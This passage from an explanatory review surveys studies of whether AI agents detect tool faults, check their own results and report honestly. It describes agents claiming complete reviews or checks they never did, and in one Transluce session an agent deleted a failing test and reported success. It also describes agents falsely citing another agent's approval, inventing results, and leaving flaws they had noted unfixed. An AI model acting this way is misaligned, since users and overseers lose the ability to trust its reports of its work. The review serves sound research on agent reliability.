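The wrong value was the only silent error; the other faults came with an error message. Six models worked on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, some without a fault. A language model then read the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand, its judgments matched those labels 85.9 percent of the time.

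| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% | 88.0–94.5% |
| Error: tool unavailable | 273 | 91.2% | 86.5–95.2% |
| Error: unknown parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 86.3–95.4% |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Normal result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The three error messages require different responses, since an agent can repeat a call that timed out but must find another way if the tool is gone. Yet agents reacted to all three about equally often, 91.3 percent of the time overall. Whether an agent reacts therefore seems to depend more on the message itself than on the kind of fault.

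Agents also complained in 26.8 percent of cases where the result was normal (last row). Some agents that received a wrong value would therefore probably have complained anyway, so the 58.8 percent overstates how often the error itself prompted a complaint. If agents make such complaints equally often with and without a fault, the wrong value added 32 percentage points. Without the fault, agents would have accepted the result in about 73 of every 100 cases, so the wrong value prompted a complaint in about 44 percent of those (32 of 73). The same calculation gives 88 percent for error messages. A high detection rate can mean very little without a baseline. In Seaquest, for example, the monitors that missed no failures also raised an alarm in almost every normal game.

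An agent can treat a result as a problem without checking it, for example by responding to an error message. To recognize a wrong value, it has to compare the value with something else. It could compare a fuel level with the tank's capacity, for instance.

Agents show the same weakness with faults that nobody planted. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) tested an agent with 15 biological databases and similar tools. They noticed that the agent generally told the user when a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that a length limit might have made a result incomplete. They did not measure how often this happened.

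### Reasoning models and a prompt to check

Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, with ordinary models from the same family. The three pairs were two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5; DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3; and two Qwen3 models. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered from the fault about as often.

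The difference in detection was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while the 4 points for DeepSeek could be due to chance. The difference may also partly reflect the method, because Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote. An agent that noticed a fault and changed course without comment counted as not having noticed. The reasoning models also had only 2,048 tokens for thinking (a token is a short piece of text), and all six models are well behind current ones.

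In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' prompt telling them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The line made almost no difference. The models treated 60.6 percent of wrong values as a problem without it and 59.6 percent with it.

Kraishan contrasts this with earlier work in which a short warning did help models spot a faulty calculator's errors. Those models had to judge a single output on request, whereas these agents had to notice the error during a task. A more specific instruction may also work better, as it did when Cao and colleagues told Codex what its checks were for.

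Wrong values caused few later problems that could have exposed them. Runs with a wrong value left the simulated services in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, only slightly less often than two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3 percent). A wrong value that the agent only reads may change its report without affecting the bookings or files.

### How often a wrong result led to a check

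Kraishan's figures show what agents said about a result. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, recorded whether agents looked for new evidence. They gave agents small tables and questions about them, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tools changed a tool's output but left the table intact. For example, the tool might return $450,000 for Store A when the table lists that amount for Store B.

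Tao and Yin count a check if the agent uses a tool after the altered output to obtain new, relevant evidence. Inspecting the rows counts, but repeating the first answer in other words doesn't, and neither does a general remark that the result may need verification. They distinguish these outcomes:

- adoption without checking: the agent gives the altered answer without having run a check or pointed out a problem
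- adoption after a check: the agent runs a check but still gives the altered answer
- recovery: the agent runs a check or points out a problem, and gives the correct answer

An agent that reports Store A straight away has adopted the error without checking. If it queries the table again but still reports Store A because the program has altered that output too, it has adopted the error after a check. If it looks at the rows and reports Store B, it has recovered. The final answer is wrong in both of the first two cases, so it doesn't show whether the agent looked for new evidence.

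Tao and Yin tested a GPT model in three scaffolds on 118 tasks. The model adopted an error in the output without checking it in 37.6 percent of the affected runs with LangGraph, 52.9 percent with smolagents and 26.7 percent with AutoGen. It solved between 92 and 99 percent of tasks with normal output, and this share fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the output contained an error. The adoption rates may be slightly too low, because the scoring program missed two of the ten cases of unchecked adoption that human raters found in a separate sample.

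The kind of error seemed to matter too. These rates are averages over nine combinations of model and scaffold:

| What the altered output contained | Agent ran a check | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Total, average or rate multiplied by some factor | 21% | 62% |
| Wrong item in a ranking | 17% | 37% |
| Wrong name attached to a value | 21% | 55% |
| Treatment and control groups exchanged | 18% | 50% |
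| Outdated description of the data | 67% | 33% |
| Meanings of two columns exchanged | 46% | 0% |
| Misleading selection of evidence | 44% | 22% |

Agents checked more often when the error was in a description of the data or the evidence for an answer than when it was in a calculated value. But the tasks also differed for each kind of error, so the table doesn't show that the kind of error caused the difference.

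Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph showed an even larger contrast. With one ordinary attempt per task, it ran a check in 1 of 40 runs with a numerical error (3 percent) and in 76 percent of 59 runs with other errors. It made about as many tool calls on both kinds of task, 2.3 and 2.4 per run, so it wasn't necessarily more careful with the other errors. The altered output may have come earlier in the runs with other errors, so that the agent's next ordinary step counted as a check.

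Even without checks, Haiku adopted only 8 of the 40 numerical errors. The correct value may often have remained visible in the same output. In a small follow-up by Tao and Yin using penguin data, all four altered outputs from single attempts still contained the correct answer next to the wrong one. Avoiding a planted error therefore doesn't prove that the agent suspected it.

### Retrying and checking

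In the main experiment, the program altered only the first suitable output. Any later look at the data could show the correct values, whether or not the agent suspected an error. An agent that simply starts the task again may therefore get the right answer by luck. To separate this effect from the effect of checking, Tao and Yin compared four procedures with Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Procedure | Tasks solved despite the altered output |
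|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts; the second answer counts | 100% |
| A second attempt that receives the first answer and an instruction to check it | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of ranges, units, labels and sources in both attempts | 97% |

The success rate rose by 8 points with the checklist and by 11 points with an ordinary retry that included no instruction to check. Without the retry for comparison, the checklist would seem to have caused the 8-point gain. The retry is a strong control because it gives the agent the same opportunity to see correct data.

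The retry's lead over the simple instruction to check is less certain because the scoring program rejected some correct answers. On 20 tasks that human raters also scored, the success rate for that instruction was 80 percent according to the program but 100 percent according to the raters, the same as for the retry. The instructions to check therefore showed no advantage over a retry, but they may not have done worse. All three procedures with a second attempt took about twice as long as a single attempt.

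The data that the second attempt received made a much larger difference. In another experiment, Tao and Yin started from a wrong first answer on 24 tasks and ran both a retry and a review twice on each task. With correct data, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the data contained the same error again, none of the retries or reviews did.

Agents can also run a check and still adopt the error. Tao and Yin repeated the comparison of the two-attempt procedures using a program that could alter every suitable output. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked but still gave the altered answer. In 78 of these, every check had returned altered data too. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered output, but the scoring program could identify the correct answer in that output in only one run. Most of these agents therefore probably had no good evidence from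 their checks that the answer was wrong.

### Implausible values and broken expectations

A value of an absurd size should easily trigger a self-check, but neither Kraishan nor Tao and Yin compared how agents react to small and large errors. Kraishan changed numbers by 20 to 60 percent but reports a single detection rate for all wrong values. Tao and Yin labelled some tasks by the severity of the error, but the values did not always differ between labels.

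The evidence that odd figures trigger checks comes from individual runs. In *Organon*, for example, the agent found a faulty rule of its own after noticing that most of its helpers had received the same instruction. It had meant to give them a mixture, so the figure also conflicted with its expectation. Many errors produce plausible figures. If a tool attaches the correct revenue to the wrong store, the amount is still plausible, as was the 4.0 percent return rate in the packaging example.

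An agent can notice when a result conflicts with something it already knows, such as when a list has become shorter or a stock symbol belongs to another company. Kraishan saw agents do this, but also saw some play down the inconsistency when they reported to the user. A conflict may therefore lead an agent to invent an explanation instead of running a check.

Researchers have varied agents' expectations, but not in a way that isolates whether a conflict with an expectation triggers a check. Kraishan added a line telling agents to compare results with what they expected, but did not vary how strongly the results conflicted with those expectations. Tao and Yin's checklist named things to compare, but it came with an instruction to check. The agents that received Eulig's misleading background rejected its false statement, but the calculation that led them to do so was part of their analysis,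 and Eulig did not count extra checks. A better test would give agents the same wrong figure with and without an earlier figure that contradicts it.

### Visible tests

If an agent has a test it can run, a wrong value can produce an error message. Kraishan's results suggest that the agent will usually react to the message, but they don't show that it will run the test. The agent that proved n + m = m + n in Coq ran the compiler, but the task required it to.

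A recommendation to test doesn't have the same effect on every model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one model almost never wrote a new test file and another almost always did, although both had the same instructions. This comparison between models doesn't measure the effect of making a test available.

Neither study by itself shows whether a visible test makes agents check more. To find out, researchers could give an agent the same task with and without a test file and count how often it checks its figures. They would also have to separate the effect of the test from the effect of any instruction to run it. Monitors that turn silent errors into error messages avoid part of the problem of getting agents to check, because they run automatically.

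### A stated reviewer

Xinya Du tested a related trigger in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, a preliminary study of Anthropic's coding agent. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes 855 sessions with four versions of the instructions:

- the task alone
- the task and a statement that the code would become training data for a new model
- the same statement, with the addition that no human would review the code
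- the statement about training data, with the addition that a senior engineer would review every line and approve it by name

In one of the two tasks, the agent had to write faster code for graphics processors. According to Zafar, sessions in which the agent expected no review ran 25 percent longer and took 22 percent more turns, apparently compared with sessions that gave it only the task. Sessions with the named reviewer were slightly shorter, but the difference could be due to chance. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten programs passed the study's tests under every version of the instructions.

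An earlier run showed a similar increase, from an average of 608 seconds for the task alone to 865 seconds when the agent expected no review, according to the Hong Kong news report *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (unwire.hk, 2026). In the other task, repairing a training program, the agent took 19 percent more turns when it expected no review, but the median time hardly changed.

Du suggested that the agent may have spent the extra time checking its work, but unwire.hk stresses that the cause is unknown. Time and turns are poor measures of checking, since an agent can also use them to try another design or correct a mistake. If the extra time and turns did reflect checking, the result would be surprising, because the agent would have checked more when it expected nobody else to check.

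The comparison with the task alone also doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewer, because the statement about training data changes too. Comparing the no-reviewer version with the named-reviewer version is better, since both mention training data. Even then, the longer sessions don't show that the agent tested the right things. In AppWorld, Codex knew that nobody would check the reports, and the checks in its programs still missed nearly all failures.

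### Remaining budget

An agent may skip checks when it is running out of time or tool calls, or keep checking when it has plenty left, but the evidence for this is weak. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running Opus 4.6 to build a C compiler. He remarked that Claude "can't tell time" and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, according to SoylentNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 spends $20K trying to write a C compiler* (2026). He observed this in a single project and did not compare different time or tool-call budgets. His remark also concerns tests of code, not checks of reported figures.

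Each experiment on wrong values used a fixed limit on the agent's actions. Kraishan allowed up to 15 tool calls per trial, and 27 percent of trials reached that limit. Tao and Yin allowed ten steps per attempt. Neither study can therefore show whether agents would have checked more with a higher limit.

Du used different time limits, 20 minutes in an earlier run and 60 minutes in a later one. But the later run was also larger, and the limit affects how many sessions finish as well as how the agent behaves. Testing this trigger would require telling agents how much budget remained and counting their checks at the same stage of the task. Otherwise, agents with a larger budget might run more checks only because they had worked longer.

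### Disappointing and welcome results

An agent might also check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one. In the packaging example, the 4.0 percent rate was good news, so the agent may have had less reason to question it. If agents behave this way, they would miss errors that favour the hoped-for conclusion more often than errors against it, and their reports would be too optimistic even if they never invented a figure.

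This hypothesis is untested. Kraishan, Tao and Yin, and Du did not compare how agents treat good and bad news. Tao and Yin included an error that reversed the sign of a change, turning growth into decline. This error might have offered a clue, but their program sometimes altered the wrong number, and they left the error out of their comparison of error types.

Evidence from individual cases is mixed. The inflated scores that Meng and colleagues found in some machine-written papers would fit the hypothesis but may have other causes. In *Organon*, however, the agent repeated its measurement after recording a speedup, even though the result was welcome.

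The packaging data could be used to test directly whether a disappointing result prompts agents to check their work. In one version, the unreadable dates would hide returns of the new packaging and make it look better. In the other, the researchers would swap the labels "old" and "new", so that the same error made the new packaging look worse. The 500 missing orders would be equally easy to find in both versions. If agents checked their two groups against the total more often when the new packaging looked worse, the disappointing result would be the likely reason.

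## What do agents do and report once they have found a problem?

A check that exposes an error helps only if the agent then corrects the error or reports it to the user. Terminal agents corrected about 49 percent of the errors their first checks exposed, and they may not have reported some of the rest.

In the packaging example, the agent could report the false 4.0 percent return rate in several ways. It might never notice that its two groups leave out 500 orders. It might notice the gap, mention it in a note and still conclude that the new packaging has halved returns. Or it might write that it had compared the groups with the total when it had not. The figure is equally wrong in each case, but a careful reader could find the note about the missing orders, whereas a false claim to have checked gives the reader a reason to trust the figure.

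### Flaws that agents write down and leave in place

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written report. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task described what was known and what remained unexplained, but withheld the paper's findings. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once. The resulting 800 trajectories, averaging 92 steps each, make up AutoResearchEval.

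Every run ended with a review in which the agent was supposed to examine its own report. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents start a check unprompted, but a lot about what they do with the outcome. Agents didn't always carry out the review. One left the field for its report's weakest point as "To be filled in Stage F".

Experts read complete trajectories, including the code, logs and data files, and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. They assigned each pattern to one of four broad causes: claims that don't match the evidence, shallow reasoning, a lack of scientific integrity, and engineering faults. An AI judge then searched all 800 trajectories for the patterns. Engineering faults, such as crashes and broken commands, made up only 7.9 percent of what it found.

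| What the judge found | Kind of failure | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final review missed a fatal error | Not noticing | 62.8% |
| The agent identified a severe flaw in its review but didn't fix it | Noticing without acting | 82.5% |
| The agent acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | Noticing without acting | 60.8% |
| The code differed fundamentally from the method described | Reporting work not done | 72.1% |
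| The report made claims that no code or log supported | Reporting work not done | 60.5% |

The most common of the 45 patterns was a severe flaw that the agent found but did not fix. One trajectory can contain several patterns, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. At least 362 of the 800 trajectories must have contained both this pattern and a fatal error that the agent missed.

In one run, the agent had to test whether a small, interpretable model could forecast the energy needed for heating and cooling as well as a neural network. It trained both on real data and reported that the small model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network explained only 7.6 percent of the variation in the data, hardly better than predicting the average every time. The agent itself noted that such networks typically explain more than 60 percent. The comparison therefore showed only that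 the network had failed to learn.

The agent recognized this and wrote in its review that the network was "almost certainly broken" and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". This was a good result audit, since the agent compared a figure with the range it expected and drew the right conclusion. But it didn't retrain the network or compare the small model with a simple forecast that repeats the last known value, though it could have done either. The audit also didn't change the report, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent.

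Another run shows a weaker form of the same failure. The agent's score was the average of six sub-problems, each measured against a published method, with negative values for worse results. One sub-problem scored −12.1, which pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent identified it as the dominant problem and tried to improve it, then decided that the data didn't allow much more progress. It spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it already beat the published method, and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added 0.07 to the average, as much as reducing the large deficit by about 3.4 percent would have. Fei and colleagues consider the effort misplaced, although they don't show that the agent was wrong about the data.

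By contrast, a third agent didn't notice its error. It calculated statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, and got 23 percent. Its formula counted a factor of six twice, and the standard calculation gives between 8 and 14 percent. In its review, the agent called the power analysis the paper's strongest contribution and named a different passage, which it had already worded cautiously, as the weakest point.

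### How reliable is the 82.5 percent figure?

Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 trajectories. Agreement was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts had reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of refining the definitions.

These are averages over many patterns, and the researchers don't report agreement for each one. They are less confident in the patterns in the shallow reasoning group, which are harder to judge from files and logs. This group includes the unfixed flaw and the missed fatal error. It doesn't include acknowledging contrary evidence and then ignoring it, and that pattern's 60.8 percent rate also suggests that agents often notice problems without acting on them. Still, the judge found an average of 16 patterns per trajectory,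 so it may have set a low threshold for failure.

The 82.5 percent is also the share of trajectories with at least one such flaw, not the share of flaws that agents left unfixed, so it can't be compared directly with the repair rate of terminal agents. An agent that repaired nine flaws and left the tenth would still count toward it. Some agents may have had little time left to fix a flaw when they found it. Every run had a limit on time and on the amount of text the model could process, and Fei and colleagues did not examine how failures related to the remaining budget.

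The paper concludes that current models lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their work, revise it and question how they reached it. It attributes this to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight model-scaffold combinations. But each model ran in only one scaffold, six of the eight used Claude Code, and all followed the same stages, so the comparison can't show how much a different scaffold would have helped.

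Some models invented results far more often than others. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 trajectories with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. But unfixed flaws were among the ten most common patterns in seven of the eight combinations.

### Evidence that changes nothing

An agent can also ignore a result without calling it a problem. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in more than 25,000 runs from eight scientific domains. In some domains, the agent had to follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while in others it had to work out something hidden, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra or which ions are in a solution.

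The researchers had a language model label every step of a run as, for example, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or revising a belief. The model also marked which steps drew on which others. If an agent recorded a spectrum and then didn't use it, this would count as ignored evidence.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and didn't use it | 68% |
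| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent never revised a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Agents that leave evidence unused or keep their first hypothesis are not always reasoning badly, since the hypothesis may be correct and some results need no response. That may be why agents left evidence unused most often in tasks with a known procedure (82 percent of runs) and least often in tasks that required a hypothesis (60 percent). But 60 percent is still high for tasks that agents can solve only by using the evidence.

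The study can't distinguish agents that missed a conflict from agents that noticed it but didn't act. If an agent doesn't mention a result again, the record doesn't show whether it recognized a conflict. In AutoResearchEval, the judge could count a flaw as noticed only if the agent had written it down.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would succeed more often if they continued from the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to raise the success rate when the task was to predict properties with machine learning, but when agents had to identify molecules or ions, it rose only if they received almost the entire run.

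The models in this study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all well behind current ones. Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained differences in success, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that better scaffolds alone can't solve the problem, but they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither was built to make the agent respond to contrary evidence.

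### Reports of checks that did not happen

One AutoResearchEval agent compared two historical texts, one that stressed environment and one that stressed heredity. Its report described a "robustness check" in which the agent had listed 30 statements from the first text and 14 from the second. The code contained no such lists, only 10 scores for one text and 11 for the other, all of which the agent itself had assigned. An AI grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave the run full marks.

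*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents claim work they haven't done. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a collection of at least 100 files, write a one-page summary, and explain how it chose what to review. The task might be to decide whether a payment service is ready for release or whether a collection of mathematical proofs is correct. Each collection fits in each model's context window.

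The researchers compared the agent's final report with its tool calls. They counted a file as seen if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output. This is a generous rule, because an agent could see one line of a long file and get credit for the whole file. They had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs:

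| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the skipped files. This rate ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

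Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had seen every file. They missed more because they had read less, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8 percent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

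Even agents that had read all the lines needed to recognize a defect failed to report it 16.8 percent of the time. Smyth and colleagues looked at this more closely by giving a model a single faulty proof to approve. When the model approved it, its report corrected the faulty step without mentioning the change. The model had apparently described the argument it expected to find. It also wrote that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

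Dividing the work among several agents helped in most respects. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to helper agents or forbade it to. Agents reported 69.6 percent of the defects with helpers and 49.9 percent without them. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 without helpers to 195 of 600 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Across all runs, misleading reports still fell from about 46 to about 30 percent.

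These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and scattered the evidence because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The files were also presented as other people's work, so the tests didn't cover agents checking their own figures. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file might also falsely claim to have checked every total, but OverclaimBench doesn't test this.

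### False reports in everyday use

Serious cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. Selena Zhang analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). In about 2 percent, the agent severely misrepresented its success. In some of these, it falsely claimed that another agent had reviewed and approved its work.

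The 2 percent and OverclaimBench's 80.4 percent measure different things. Zhang counted only severe cases, as a share of all sessions, including short tasks that the agent may have completed without trouble. Smyth and colleagues looked only at runs in which the agent had left work undone, and they also counted runs in which it didn't mention the unfinished work.

In one of the Transluce sessions, an agent removed a test that had revealed a problem and left the problem out of its report. The agent had to convert a set of tests to a new version of a program. In its reasoning, it noted that it had removed one test because the test was failing, and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then told the user that it had converted the tests, with a green check mark beside the statement.

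False reports also take up users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined conversations in which an agent later admitted that a report had been wrong. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The most common error was overstating success. Other agents misreported what they had observed, credited a claim to the wrong evidence or gave a faulty technical explanation. The sample includes only errors that came to light, so it can't show how much damage undiscovered ones do.

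A much smaller audit shows how hard it can be to classify a false claim. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements on an agent platform that a fault in its software had been fixed. Four failed because the researchers could not confirm the fix in the file that the announcement named. But for three of these, the relevant code existed in another file or folder, so the announcement may have given the wrong location. For the fourth, the researchers found the code in the right file and could not reproduce their own verdict. One of the researchers also operated the account that made the announcements. The 40 percent failure rate is therefore very weak evidence about how often agents invent a repair.

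### Developers' own tests

AI companies also measure false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. According to the card for Opus 5, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the problems found in coding work.

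These are the developers' own tests, run on tasks that the developers chose. A better score may reflect a real improvement, but it may not carry over to other kinds of work. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, rewarded it for admitting failure, and reported that it made fewer false claims about its work than the earlier model o3. Yet in OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. When runs in which the models didn't mention the gap are included, 93.6 percent of the incomplete runs were misleading.

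Anthropic's Opus 5 did best in the same benchmark. It admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs and claimed to have read everything in the other 36. The researchers had refined the tasks on Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder for Opus 5 than for other models. Across the Claude and GPT families, however, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an agent misled the reader after an incomplete review. They didn't test earlier generations, so they couldn't tell whether models have become more honest over time.

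## Why do agents accept results they could have tested?

In the packaging example, the agent could have found its error by adding two numbers its own script had printed. An agent may accept such a result for four main reasons. It may make the same mistake in its check as in its work. It may question its own text less than text from someone else. Its training may have rewarded finished tasks without rewarding reliable checks. Or the check may take more effort than it is worth. All four explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

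### The work and the check share a mistake

An agent that misreads a task may write its test from the same misreading. In the sign-up example, recounting the "abandoned" column would have repeated the agent's mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on independent checks of software written by agents, explains that a program can pass the agent's own tests even though neither the program nor the tests match what the user wanted. The paper calls this a common-mode failure, a term it takes from the software researchers Knight and Leveson.

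Suppose the work and the check share the mistake behind a fraction s of all errors, so that the check cannot find them. If the check misses the other errors at a rate m, then:

total miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m

Suppose s is 0.3 and m is 0.1. Of 100 errors, the check misses the 30 shared ones and 7 of the other 70, for a total miss rate of 37 percent. A second, independent pass of the same check finds most of those 7 but none of the 30, so the miss rate falls only to about 31 percent. Further passes cannot bring it below 30 percent.

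The explanation therefore predicts that repeating a check soon stops helping. The terminal agents' first checks missed 38.6 percent of wrong solutions, but we can't tell from this figure how many of those mistakes were shared. If none were, a second independent pass would reduce the miss rate to about 15 percent; if all were, the rate would stay at 38.6 percent. A rate that stayed high would not be conclusive evidence for the explanation, because some errors are hard to find for other reasons and would also survive a second pass.

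Better evidence comes from running agents' tests on programs known to be right or wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran the tests on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs written for the same request. A perfect set of tests would pass every correct program and fail every wrong one.

| Model | Test sets that passed the correct program | Test sets that failed wrong programs |
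|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Fable 5's tests rejected only 13 percent of the wrong programs, yet about 44 percent of its test sets rejected the correct one. Its tests therefore accepted wrong programs more often than the correct one, as the explanation predicts if the tests and the wrong programs came from the same misreading. But the 13 percent figure comes from only seven software projects, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 29 percent. Kimi K3's and GLM-5.2's tests rejected wrong programs more often than the correct one. Tests can also reject a correct program for trivial reasons, such as expecting a different function name.

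Two other studies found many failures that agents' own tests had missed. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests and a program and revises both. Most of its failed programs passed the agent's own tests but not the hidden ones. When a program fails a test, the agent has to decide which is wrong. If it changes correct code to satisfy a faulty test, or drops a valid test to keep faulty code, the program passes the agent's tests even though it is wrong.

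*FeatureArc* identified 239 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. None of these stages had started from one that had already failed. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4 percent of them, and a missed case or an incomplete program in 24.3 percent. This shows that tests can address every requirement and still check the wrong behaviour. The 54.4 percent doesn't measure s, though, because wrong logic doesn't have to carry over into a test. In comparisons within the same task and stage, 52.9 percent of the attempts that ended with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9 percent of those that ended with failing self-tests.

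In *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Brilliant similarly argues that a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct if the same weaknesses produce both the answer and the evaluation. Repeated self-criticism may then raise the model's confidence without improving the answer.

Agents find most of their errors, so shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two accounts of how a model could judge its answer. If the model's confidence came only from the process that produced the answer, it would always be most confident in the answer it had chosen and could never detect an error. Detecting one requires a signal that is at least partly independent of that process. Many missed errors also have a simpler cause. In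 Seaquest, the programs' checks often didn't cover the result.

### Models question their own text less

A model may be able to recognize an error but fail to look for it in text it wrote. If so, it should correct the same error more often when the error appears to come from someone else.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. The test has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 mathematics problems with real errors from earlier model solutions.

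Tsui counted how often the model still reached the correct answer, and defined a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's text / success rate with the error in the user's text)

If a model corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's message but only 20 percent in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 percent. Across 14 open models without a separate reasoning phase, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The models could correct many of these errors, since they did so when the errors appeared in a user's message.

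The blind spot was much smaller or absent in reasoning models. It is also weak evidence of how many of its own errors a model would catch if they were attributed to someone else. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. This is a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because of a misunderstanding that persists regardless of who appears to have made the error.

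In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a test that more closely resembled an agent checking its intermediate results. They inserted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some cases the claim appeared only in the reasoning. In others, an identical copy also appeared as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. A language model judged whether the audited model had explicitly called the claim wrong.

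In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, at least one of these placements clearly increased the share of explicit corrections. The largest gain in each of those ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7 percent of the wrong claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and 70.0 percent when they also appeared as memory entries. Repeating the claim within the reasoning helped far less, so the gain didn't come only from drawing attention to the claim.

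However, the models' final answers hardly improved. Final accuracy changed by at most 17 points in either direction, which could be due to chance with 30 tasks per combination. Often a model calculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, but an agent that does this may leave the old value in its report. In all of these tasks, the model had also failed to correct the inserted claim without an audit, so the gains don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

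Chen and colleagues think that models have learned to respond to outside messages but not to treat a claim in their own reasoning as something they can reject. A general warning about errors was not a substitute for moving the claim into an outside message. When the researchers warned Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it flagged only 3.3 percent of the wrong claims.

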